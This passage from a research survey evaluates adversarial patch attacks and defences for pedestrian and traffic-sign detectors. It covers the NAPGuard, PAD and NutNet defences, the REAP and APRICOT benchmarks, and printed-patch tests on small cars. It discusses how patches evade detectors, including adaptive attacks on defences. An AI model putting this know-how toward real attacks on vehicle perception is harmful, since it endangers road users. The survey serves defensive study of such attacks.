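The three leaders are within one percentage point of each other, and their order depends on the detector. On YOLOv7, NAPGuard raised AP from 65.1% to 77.7%, while NutNet, the overall winner, lowered it to 63.7%. They differ more in speed. PAD took about 30 seconds per image and NutNet took 71 milliseconds. Even NutNet is too slow to process every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera one at a time.

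The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, but their guarantees hold only for a limited number and size of patches. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2% and NutNet 87.4%. These figures measure performance against one known attack, so they don't reflect ObjectSeeker's guarantee against unknown ones.

Some earlier papers scored defences by how accurately they located the patch, which Zheng and colleagues found misleading. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Against the T-SEA attack, PAD and SAC located the patch about equally well, with IoUs of 24% and 21% respectively, but the AP for people was 73.6% with PAD and 48.8% with SAC.

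A defence may stop an attack by covering only part of the patch, or it may find the patch but cover the person too. AP for people is a better guide than how accurately the defence locates the patch, because it measures whether the detector finds the people again. Zheng and colleagues support this by showing that AP agrees well with the attack success rate after the defence, though some agreement is expected because both scores depend on the same detections.

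### Natural-looking patches and adaptive attacks

Most of the defences did little against naturalistic patches, which attackers design to look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog. NAPGuard raised AP from 36.6% to 79.2% against T-SEA, but only from 71.2% to 74.0% against DM-NAP, a naturalistic attack. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between naturalistic and other patches, although the usual explanation for the weaker defence was that other patches contain more conspicuous fine detail.

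The team measured how similar the patches look to a neural network. The ordinary patches mostly resembled one another, while the naturalistic ones lay further away, so a defence trained on ordinary patches had few examples similar to the naturalistic ones. Retraining three defences on the new dataset supports this account. NAPGuard's AP against DM-NAP rose from 71.4% to 85.7%. SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3% against AdvCloak, a patch that the team had kept out of the training data. Ordinary patches made with the TC-EGA attack on YOLOv2 were also unlike the others, and they too evaded NAPGuard and Adyolo.

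Without any defence, the detectors still had an AP above 70% against naturalistic patches, so there was less to restore, and the small gains overstate how dangerous these patches were. With NAPGuard, the final AP was similar for T-SEA and DM-NAP. A natural-looking patch is more likely to evade the defence but loses much of its effect on the detector.

In most of these tests, the attacker optimised the patch against the detector and ignored the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for both. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could defeat several of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS detects abrupt changes between pixels, so an attacker could evade it with a smoother patch. Zmask and Jedi were harder to defeat because they detect properties that make a patch effective, and removing these weakened the attack. DIFFender, last in the main ranking, was less susceptible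 than NutNet because its image generator is partly random, which makes it harder to optimise against.

PAD was almost unaffected, but the attack may have been too weak to show that PAD is robust. PAD relies on Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects, and the team could not trace gradients through it, so they instead used an indirect attack that made the patch blend in with its surroundings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that defences that only obstruct gradients often fail once an attacker finds a way around the obstruction.

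### From photographs to road scenes

Like all AP scores, those of Zheng and colleagues count a badly fitting box as a miss. An attack can therefore lower AP more than another while making the detector miss people entirely in fewer images. When Cao and colleagues made patches on YOLOv5 and tested them on INRIA, their own attack cut mAP to 34.2%, while T-SEA cut it only to 55.7%. But the detector missed at least one person entirely in 21.7% of images under their attack and 28.4% under T-SEA. Similarly, a defence could raise AP by improving the boxes around people the detector was still finding despite the attack.

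Cao and colleagues also argue that patches made on small photographs lose much of their effect on large road images, but their results support this for only some of the detectors used to make the patch. The table shows mAP under the T-SEA attack, averaged over seven other detectors. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Detector used to make the patch | INRIA | COCO | Seven road datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
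| YOLOv2 | 31.6% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 24.6% | 30.6% | 48.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 53.9% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 55.7% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66.6% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| SSD | 64.6% | 54.6% | 43.4% |

Patches made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4 were clearly weaker on the road images, but those made on SSD, another common detector, were stronger. Results also differed a great deal between the road datasets. With the YOLOv2 patch, mAP was 64.0% on KITTI and 40.4% on BDD100K, although their images are almost equally wide, so resolution is at most part of the explanation.

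The size of a pedestrian relative to the frame probably also matters. Cao and colleagues placed half of their training photographs on a blank canvas of 1,920 × 1,920 pixels, so that people kept their size in pixels but filled less of the image. Patches generally transferred better when a larger share of the photographs was placed on the canvas. Together with a new loss, this change lowered average mAP under the YOLOv2 patch from 52.2% to 37.4% on the road datasets.

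### What a defence ranking can support

The move to road scenes also affects defences. Cao and colleagues tested two of the three leaders, PAD and NAPGuard, against their own patch. They measured PAD by the share of images in which the detector missed at least one person entirely:

| Dataset | Without PAD | With PAD |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| KITTI | 38.4% | 50.7% |
| BDD100K | 60.0% | 57.3% |
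| nuImages (related to nuScenes) | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| A2D2 (Audi's road dataset) | 43.1% | 48.4% |

PAD helped on INRIA but made results worse on two of the four road datasets. It often missed the patch or marked buildings behind pedestrians instead. NAPGuard's AP for locating patches fell from 99.5% on INRIA to between 42.9% and 58.2% on the road images. This drop is weaker evidence, because success at locating the patch is a poor guide to how well the detector recovers. Cao and colleagues conclude that both defences handle small objects poorly.

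PAD also lost its high rank when Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone. It tended to mistake people for patches and mask them, so several defences that it had beaten on digital images outperformed it. Most of the other defences that had done well on digital images also did well in the phone test.

A ranking on INRIA and COCO is therefore useful for rejecting weak defences. A defence that fails on large, clear pictures of people is unlikely to work on distant pedestrians, and one that needs 30 seconds per image is too slow for a moving car. The ranking is less useful for choosing among the best defences, because their scores are nearly equal and their order changes with the detector and the camera. It also covers only people, so a manufacturer would need separate tests for signs and vehicles.

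No published study seems to repeat this ranking on a real moving vehicle. The closest is *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares the defence of the same name with five others, including LGS, SAC and Jedi. AdROD generates new variants of the detector for every frame, so an attacker can't know which ones to optimise against. It did best on synthetic benchmarks, against printed patches and in a simulated drive towards a patched stop sign. This suggests that a defence that clearly leads on images can also lead in a simulated car, but the study does not test Zheng and colleagues' ranking.

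Wu and colleagues also had to adapt their defence to a car's computing power. On a small onboard computer, a single detector processed 66.9 frames a second, but ten variants running together processed only 5.4. They therefore added a mode that runs one detector and a tracker, and switches on the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

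## Patches rendered onto real street photographs

The detector benchmarks described so far paste each patch onto an image with little regard for the scene. They may vary its size and angle at random, but the patch can still face the camera on a sign that is turned away, or stay bright on a sign in shade. Hingun and colleagues built REAP to find out how much this matters. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs, with the data needed to draw any patch onto each sign at the right angle and brightness. The team also ran the same kind of attack on simple synthetic signs, which makes REAP the most direct test so far of whether results on a simple digital benchmark predict those on a more realistic one.

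### How REAP places a patch on a sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street images. Vistas includes the exact outline of every sign but puts all signs in a single class. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) introduced a related dataset with more than 300 classes of sign but no outlines. Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on the related dataset, where it was about 98% accurate, and used it to label the signs in Vistas. They checked doubtful cases by hand.

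The benchmark has two versions. The main one, also called REAP, keeps the 100 most common sign classes. REAP-S groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, such as circle, octagon, small diamond and large diamond, so a detector can classify a sign without reading it.

Each REAP-S class has a roughly standard physical size, so REAP can define patches in inches. The octagon's standard width is 36 inches, so a 10-inch patch spans 28% of it at any distance. On a distant octagon 30 pixels wide, the patch is about eight pixels wide. This avoids a problem with cropped signs, where the patch has as many pixels on a distant sign as on a near one. The standard sizes are approximate because they follow a US guideline and the photographs come from many countries. Even stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches. A real 10-inch patch would span 42% of a 24-inch sign, so REAP draws the patch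 too small on those signs and too large on 48-inch ones.

Software fits an ellipse or a polygon to a sign's outline to find its angle. If the shape doesn't match the classifier's label, a person checks the sign. The software then marks four keypoints, either corners of the polygon or the ends of the ellipse's two axes. Matching these to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign determines a perspective transform $t_g$, which tilts the patch to match the sign. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they use a simpler transform that ignores perspective.

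The lighting step changes each pixel value of the patch $p$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, to

$$p_{\text{relit}}=\alpha p+\beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and the 20th. Suppose these percentiles are 0.45 and 0.15 on a sign in shade (invented values). Then $\alpha=0.30$ and $\beta=0.15$, so white becomes 0.45 and black becomes 0.15. The patch keeps its pattern but loses 70% of its contrast. The finished image is

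$$x'=(1-t_g(m))\odot x+t_g(m)\odot t_g(\alpha p+\beta),$$

which is the basic patch formula with tilt and lighting added. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can account for the rendering when optimising a patch.

### Synthetic signs compared with real ones

For the synthetic benchmark, Hingun and colleagues took one clean drawing of a sign for each REAP-S class, placed it at random on street photographs, and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. For each benchmark, they made one patch per class with full knowledge of the detector. The attack success rate (ASR) below counts signs in single images and is averaged over the 11 classes. Missed and misclassified signs both count as successes for the attacker.

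The team tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, each with and without adversarial training. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is made of two 10-by-20-inch pieces.

| Detector | Small patch, synthetic signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, synthetic signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
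| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

With the small patch, the synthetic benchmark overstated the ASR by 29 to 50 percentage points on the ordinary detectors. With the large patch, the gap shrank to between 13 and 18 points, partly because the synthetic rates were almost 100% and had little room to rise. On the adversarially trained detectors, the gap was still 35 to 48 points.

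The two benchmarks differed in both their patches and their signs, but the signs seem to account for most of the gap. On the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, patches made on synthetic signs succeeded on 43.9% of synthetic signs but only 2.7% of real ones.

The confidence threshold may also contribute. The team set it separately for the synthetic signs so that each detector missed about the same share of clean signs in both benchmarks, around 20% for Faster R-CNN. If a detector gave clean synthetic signs higher confidence scores than real ones, its threshold for synthetic signs was higher, and a patch could succeed with a smaller drop in confidence.

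### Do the benchmarks rank signs and detectors alike?

Hingun and colleagues compared the attack success rate for each class of sign to see whether the synthetic test at least ranked the classes correctly, and found no clear relationship between the two benchmarks. On Faster R-CNN, for example, large rectangular signs seemed easier to attack than medium ones in the synthetic test, with success rates of 84.8% and 50.8%. On real signs the order was reversed, with rates of 10.2% and 34.0%.

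However, their figures show more agreement than this conclusion suggests. For Faster R-CNN, the rank correlation between the two sets of class rates is roughly 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. For YOLOF, the four classes with the lowest ASR in the synthetic test also had the lowest ASR on real signs. But the synthetic test could not rank the other seven classes, which all had an ASR of 100% there and between 25.4% and 89.0% on real signs.

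The size of the sign probably explains much of the agreement. A 10-inch patch covers 23% of the smallest rectangular sign but only 6% of the largest, and on Faster R-CNN the ASR on real signs was 62.0% for the smallest and 10.2% for the largest. The scoring rule may also contribute. Under REAP-S, a patch succeeds if it makes the detector label a small rectangle as a medium one, although that mistake might not matter to a car. But a patch that made one round speed-limit sign look like another would not count as a success.

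The synthetic test could mislead a developer about how detectors rank. In that test, the adversarially trained YOLOF and the ordinary Faster R-CNN both had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 73%. On real signs, the ASR was 12.7% for YOLOF and 39.2% for Faster R-CNN. The synthetic results also depended on arbitrary settings. For many signs, changing how far the patch could rotate during optimisation moved the ASR by 20 to 40 points.

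### Why lighting matters more than angle

To find the cause of the gap, Hingun and colleagues simplified one step of the rendering at a time and measured each detector's mAP on patched signs.

| How the patch is drawn | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Full perspective and lighting | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Simpler tilt, without perspective | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| No tilt, only shifted and scaled | 49.9% | 46.0% |
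| No lighting adjustment | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Ignoring the sign's angle lowered the detectors' scores by at most about three points, while ignoring its lighting lowered them by 14 and 17. This is likely because an optimised patch often relies on strong contrast between neighbouring colours, and most real signs are duller than a digital drawing. Lighting also caused problems in the simulator used for *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), where the researchers turned off lighting effects on their patches because daylight bleached the colours.

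Lighting explains less than half of the gap between the synthetic and realistic tests, although Hingun and colleagues use it to explain why synthetic tests overestimate the ASR. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the ASR by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, while the full gaps were 34 and 50 points. The rest may come from the variety of real signs. One patch has to work on signs that are distant, partly hidden or blurred, whereas the synthetic test uses a single clean drawing.

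The small effect of angle may not extend to steep viewpoints. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that patches drawn flat onto images often seemed to work from close, oblique viewpoints where the physical patch almost never worked.

### Adversarial training of sign detectors

Adversarial training reduced the ASR of the small patch on Faster R-CNN from 39.2% to 5.1%. During training, the team generated a separate patch for each sign and put it in a random position. They optimised each patch in five steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that most increased the detector's error. Five steps produce only a weak patch, so they saved the patch and continued optimising it the next time the same image came up.

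On the 100-class REAP, the share of signs that this Faster R-CNN missed rose only from 3.1% to 3.8% with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered mAP on clean images by about five points. On REAP itself, however, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 73.3%, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary one.

After adversarial training, DINO oddly missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches. It may have learned that a patch indicates a sign. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) also warn of this risk in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, where they say that a detector trained with patches on too many objects may treat the patch as part of the object and raise false alarms. Such a detector could be vulnerable to appearing attacks,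 which Hingun and colleagues did not test.

The team also covered whole signs with a 50-by-50-inch patch. The adversarially trained DINO still classified about a third of the REAP-S signs correctly, while the patch defeated every other detector at least 99% of the time. The REAP-S classes are shapes, so DINO could classify a sign from its outline alone. With the signs covered, it misclassified 8% of small rectangles and all of the large ones, which fits this explanation. On the 100-class REAP, where shape alone does not identify the class, the attack success rate rose to 78%.

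Hingun and colleagues then checked whether their attack was too weak. They optimised a separate patch for each sign, with exact knowledge of how the patch would appear in the photograph. No real attacker has this knowledge, so they treat the result as an upper bound. The ASR rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. The YOLOF comparison uses a stronger attack than the table above. These rates are still low, but the upper bound holds only if the optimisation finds the best patch, and the team ran it for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000 to save computing time.

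Another check by Hingun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion about robustness, which they call tentative and say needs further research. Patches made on the adversarially trained YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% of signs against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, while patches made on that Faster R-CNN itself succeeded on 5.1%. The difference is small, but an attacker who knows the target should do better than one who doesn't, so the direct attack evidently did not find the strongest patch.

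### Are patches less dangerous than researchers thought?

From these results, Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. On the 100-class REAP, the small patch increased the share of missed signs by only 11 to 18 percentage points on ordinary detectors. They also write that clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs. This is true only of DINO, the most robust of the three detectors. The attack success rate was about 39% for the other two.

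The conclusion also depends on patch size. With the large patch, the ordinary detectors missed 50% to 73% of signs on REAP. The REAP team gives this result less weight because people would notice such a patch, but an attacker may need it to stay in place only until a particular car has passed. The team also points out that earlier studies with high success rates on stop signs used patches of about this size. The REAP results are therefore consistent with those studies, and they show that smaller patches work much less well.

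The large-patch figures may exaggerate the effect of the optimised pattern. The two pieces total 400 square inches, and the smallest rectangular sign is only 432, so almost any opaque sheet of that size would hide the sign. Because the main results include no plain sticker as a control, they do not separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the sign.

The attacks could also have been stronger. Hingun and colleagues optimised each patch on only five photographs for REAP and 50 for REAP-S, to leave enough signs for testing. They acknowledge that more photographs might help the attacker, and someone targeting one type of sign could collect far more. They also tested two attack methods, each with two optimisers, but mainly reported the combination that did consistently well against adversarially trained detectors. On the ordinary YOLOF, this combination reached 38.9%, while another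 reached 48.0%.

An average over classes is also a poor guide to how often an attacker who can choose the sign would succeed. On Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 3.8% of upside-down triangles, the shape of a give-way sign, and 89.1% of small diamonds. The average gives each of the 11 classes equal weight, although circles make up more than half of the signs in REAP-S. Weighting the classes by their number of signs would lower the average from 39% to about 32%.

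No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun REAP with stronger attacks or newer detectors, so it is unclear whether the low rates would hold. The closest work on adversarial training is by Bayer and colleagues, who studied YOLOv10 and patches worn by people. They made patches against the detector, trained it on them, and repeated the process on the retrained detector for up to five rounds. Each retrained detector resisted the original patches better than the ordinary one, but new patches still worked. When each round of training used only the latest patch, patches lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did, from 52%. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set helped.

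Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their results show that a detector can resist the patches in its training data and still be vulnerable to new ones. This does not refute the REAP result, because Bayer and colleagues trained each detector on a small set of premade patches, while Hingun and colleagues generated patches for each sign during training.

A small test with a real sign suggests a greater danger, at least at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one of REAP's two attack methods to make two printed bars that covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign. Four undefended classifiers labelled the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases, at distances of up to 4.6 metres. The test used only one sign, and the classifiers did not have to find it first, so the results cannot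 be compared with REAP's rates.

### How realistic is REAP?

The evidence for REAP's realism is 44 pairs of photographs. Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a real patch. They then drew the same patch digitally onto the photograph of the clean sign and compared the result with the photograph of the patched one. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners about a third closer to their true positions than shifting and scaling alone did. The typical brightness error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shaded sign in the example, where black and white are only 0.30 apart, an error of that size would be more than a third of the patch's contrast.

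The results are sensitive to the lighting method. The team chose the 20th percentile because it gave the smallest brightness error in these photographs. YOLOF's reported mAP under attack is 47.4%, but it would have been 41.7% with the 5th percentile and 50.4% with the 30th.

The check covered the patch's position and brightness but not its effect on a detector. Running the detectors on all 44 pairs would have shown whether a drawn patch fools them as often as a real one. Without that test, REAP's success rates remain unconfirmed. The comparison with synthetic signs shows only that two digital benchmarks disagree, though there are good reasons to trust REAP more. REAP also involves no vehicle or video. Each photograph shows a sign from one distance and angle and in one light, as Yuan and Zhang point out, so REAP can't show how long a patch would keep working as a car approached.

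Printing may weaken patches further. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed copies of the same patches lowered it only to 0.90. The printer changed the colour of almost every pixel, and noise from the surroundings altered pixel values from moment to moment. REAP adjusts brightness and contrast but has no separate step for a printer's colour errors, so even its lower success rates may be too high for real stickers.

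## Printed patches in front of real cameras

A photograph of a printed patch includes effects that a digital benchmark has to simulate, such as the printer's colours, the camera's lens and the light on the paper. It also takes far more work to produce than a digital image, so most researchers who print their patches test only a few scenes at short range, using phones, webcams or small model cars.

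### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released *APRICOT*, the first public dataset of printed patches photographed in everyday places. They made 60 patches against three detectors trained on COCO (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). All are appearing attacks, meaning that each patch is meant to make its detector find one of ten objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person, where there is only a printed card. Twenty volunteers took the cards, which carried patches 10 inches wide, to public places and took 1,011 photographs of them with their phones. The patch typically covers about 2% of the image.

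The team also pasted the same patches onto COCO images. The table shows how often a patch made the detector report the intended object, first in these digital images and then in the photographs. A detection counted if its confidence was above 0.3, its box overlapped the patch, and the box was at most twice as large as the patch.

| Patch made on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
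|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% → 17% | 4% → 0% | 37% → 5% |
| SSD | 8% → 14% | 23% → 6% | 7% → 4% |
| RetinaNet | 14% → 1% | 1% → 0% | 39% → 3% |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop a patch digitally and have some confidence that it will work in the real world. The nine results moderately support this, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.65 between digital and printed patches. But some results changed places, such as those for patches made on SSD, which worked better against SSD than against Faster R-CNN digitally but did the reverse once printed.

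The drop in success also has two causes that can't be separated using the table. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, so most were much larger than those in the photographs. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, those made on Faster R-CNN caused that detector to report the intended object in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. Size alone could therefore explain the lower rate in the photographs for this pairing. When any false detection counts, the rate for these small patches was still lower in photographs, at 41% compared with 80% in digital images.

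Even those false detections may not all be due to the optimised pattern. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts or umbrellas, and a brightly coloured card without that pattern might have caused some of the same errors. APRICOT contains no such cards for comparison.

### Why fixed photographs limit later use

APRICOT's patches, like those in ImageNet-Patch, cannot be adapted to a new model. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, used the dataset to test SAC, one of the defences that Zheng and colleagues later compared. They ran a different Faster R-CNN on 138 of the photographs, and the patches made it detect their intended object in only 11 (7.97%). SAC lowered this to 3 (2.17%). The 138 photographs contain only six different patches. Testing SAC against an adaptive attack would require new printed patches and new photographs.

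A defence can also score well on APRICOT merely by recognising a colourful card. Braunegg and colleagues trained one model to find adversarial patches and another to find patches of random noise. The two models had almost the same average precision on the dataset, at 94.3% and 93.6%. A defence that matches these scores could still miss a patch that looks like an ordinary picture.

APRICOT can't show whether a patch hides real objects, because it doesn't label the other objects in the scene or include matching photographs without the patch. As Yuan and Zhang point out, it also shares REAP's limitation that each photograph captures only a single view.

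### Light is harder to reproduce than angle

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used a single indoor scene so that they could change one condition at a time. They placed a printed patch near a few household objects, filmed the scene with a webcam, and tried to reproduce each change digitally. They used an existing patch made against YOLOv3 and tested it on the same detector.

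Turning the patch had similar effects in both versions, although the digital patch was stronger overall. It withstood rotations of about 40 degrees around two axes but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. Changes in light affected the two versions differently. With the camera's exposure fixed, bright light washed out the image and the printed patch stopped working, while the digital one kept working at every brightness. Under coloured light, the detector's mAP was 40% in the real scene and 14% in the digital copy, even though the team had trained a small neural network to find the best digital match.

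This agrees with REAP's finding that lighting matters more than angle. It also suggests that REAP's lighting adjustment may not be enough under coloured light, such as light from a sunset or a street lamp.

### A stop sign in front of a small car

D'Urso and colleagues tried to remove another source of error, the difference between a detector's training images and what its camera sees. They built a dataset, CompGTSRB, for the front camera of the QCar, a small research car made by Quanser. They recorded backgrounds with this camera, corrected the lens distortion, and pasted in GTSRB signs at random positions and sizes. They then reapplied the distortion so that the signs were bent like the rest of the image. To avoid bright signs on dark backgrounds, they paired each sign with a background of similar average brightness.

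They trained two versions of the detector YOLOv5 on these images, the medium-sized one to make the patches and the smallest to run on the car's own computer. So the attacker in this test knows the target's training data and general design, but not its exact weights. An image generator produced the naturalistic patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear.

For the physical test, the team attached each printed patch to a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds while the car and sign were stationary. They used five distances, three patch sizes and three positions on the sign. At 0.30 metres, the patches covered about 6%, 11% and 14% of the camera's image. The table shows how much the large patches lowered the average confidence.

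| Distance | Confidence without a patch | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The optimised patches lowered confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 at the shortest distance and by about 0.01 at the longest. Even at 0.30 metres, average confidence stayed above 0.4. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would probably still have found the sign most of the time, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would often have missed it. D'Urso and colleagues report only confidence, so the number of missed detections is unknown.

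Small differences in the table mean little because confidence in the clean sign varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with no steady trend. The team also does not report how much it varied between repeated recordings at the same distance.

### Why a plain square is needed

Any patch on a sign covers part of it, which can lower a detector's confidence whatever the patch looks like. An occlusion control is a plain patch of the same size in the same place. It allows the total effect to be split in two:

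$$C_{\text{clean}}-C_{\text{patch}}=(C_{\text{clean}}-C_{\text{plain}})+(C_{\text{plain}}-C_{\text{patch}})$$

Here $C$ is the detector's confidence with no patch, with the optimised patch or with the plain patch. The first bracket is the effect of covering the sign, and the second is the additional effect of the pattern.

At 0.30 metres, the large peacock patch lowered confidence by 0.36. A white square of the same size lowered it by 0.27, so the pattern added only 0.09. At 0.60 metres the black square lowered confidence more than any of the optimised patches, as did the white square at 0.90 metres. Without these controls, the adversarial effect would have seemed much stronger.

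The effect of the pattern is clearer with small patches than with large ones. At 0.30 metres, small white and black control squares barely changed the detector's confidence, while small optimised patches lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. Nearly all of that drop therefore came from the pattern, which makes it better evidence of an adversarial weakness than the larger drop from the large patches.

The distinction matters for choosing a defence, because training a detector to resist optimised patterns might not help it recognise a sign partly covered by plain paper. D'Urso and colleagues did not test an ordinary picture of a peacock. It would have been an even better control for these patches, because it would have shown whether the optimisation added anything to the effect of a detailed, colourful picture.

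### Transfer patches before and after printing

Zhu and colleagues included plain controls in the digital tests of AdvAD, their patch for attacking unfamiliar detectors. The table gives each detector's mAP on COCO.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Grey square | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| White square | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| T-SEA | 28.2% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
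| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| AdvAD | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

AdvAD was optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the SSD results show how well it transfers to an unfamiliar detector. On SSD, it lowered mAP by 20 points more than a white square did and by about five points more than the best earlier patch. On all three detectors, the white square lowered mAP more than grey or noise controls did, so comparing an attack only with random noise would overstate its effect.

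The physical tests of AdvAD, by contrast, produced only example images. In one test, the team printed photographs that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests the printer and the camera, but the patch keeps its ideal size and position within the scene. In the other, they placed printed patches in real scenes with vehicles and people. They describe the success rates as consistently high but give no distance or speed and show no plain patch for comparison. The digital results support the claim that AdvAD transfers between detectors, but the only evidence that it transfers to the physical world is a selection of pictures.

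Cao and colleagues tested printed patches from a moving car. They attached each patch, printed on A4 paper, to the chest of a person standing still, and filmed with a phone as the car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. The longest unbroken period in which it missed the person completely was 2.30 seconds for their own patch, 0.40 for the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, 0.30 for T-SEA and 0.17 for NAP, a natural-looking patch.

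The same four patches ranked differently in their digital tests. On YOLOv4-tiny, the detector for which they describe the physical result, at least one person went undetected in 50.5% of images with their own patch, 44.1% with T-SEA, 30.6% with NAP and 26.2% with the 2019 patch. Their patch did best in both tests, but it was only slightly ahead of T-SEA digitally and almost eight times as effective in the car. The other three differed by only a few video frames in the car, and the team gives one figure for each, so their order may be due to chance.

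*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a clearer reversal for cars seen from above. Strips placed around the car worked best digitally, but a patch on the roof worked best once printed, which Woo and Lee attribute to the roof patch's more consistent visibility. A change of detector cannot explain the reversal, because they attacked and tested the same YOLOv3 detector.

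### What small cars and stationary cameras can't show

The physical tests differ so much in design that their results can't be combined into a typical success rate.

| Study | Scenes | Distance | Speed | Physical control | Same model attacked and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braunegg and colleagues | Many public places | Varied, not measured | Still photographs | None | Both same and different |
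| Schack and colleagues | One indoor scene | Fixed scene | Stationary | Scene without a patch | Yes |
| D'Urso and colleagues | One stop sign | 0.30 to 0.90 m | Stationary | White and black squares | No, but same family and training data |
| Cao and colleagues | One road | 20 to 0 m | About 7 km/h | Blank paper | Not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | Several examples | Not stated | Not stated | Scenes without a patch | Not stated |

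The tests also cover few kinds of roadside object. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) extended them to traffic lights by placing printed patches under the lights. It demonstrated attacks on a mobile construction light in a laboratory and on fixed lights in a test area.

None of these designs represents a car approaching a sign at normal speed. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second and needs roughly another 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so it must detect a sign or a pedestrian well before it gets close. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the long failure began when the car was less than 4 metres from the person. A car moving at 7 km/h can still stop within that distance, so the failure could cause a collision. At 50 km/h, the car would cover the 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, and whether it stopped in time would depend on what it had detected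 earlier.

The distances in the QCar test are even harder to translate to a road. Assuming a patch's area in the image falls with the square of the distance, the large patch still covered about 1.6% of the image at 0.90 metres. A camera with a 60-degree field of view would have to be a little over two metres from a full-size sign for a 25-centimetre-wide patch to cover that share. At 20 metres, the patch would cover about 0.02% of the image and be about 20 pixels wide if the image were 1,920 pixels wide. The patches lost effect rapidly with distance, which suggests they would do little at braking distance, but a sharper camera or a patch optimised for long range could change that.

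A stationary camera also records nearly the same image in every frame, so fifteen seconds of video contain hundreds of frames but only one view of the sign. A camera recording 30 frames a second from a car moving at 50 km/h would capture a new view about every half metre, and the sign would appear larger and change angle as the car approached. Vibration, motion blur and automatic exposure might weaken the patch's effect or make the sign harder to detect.

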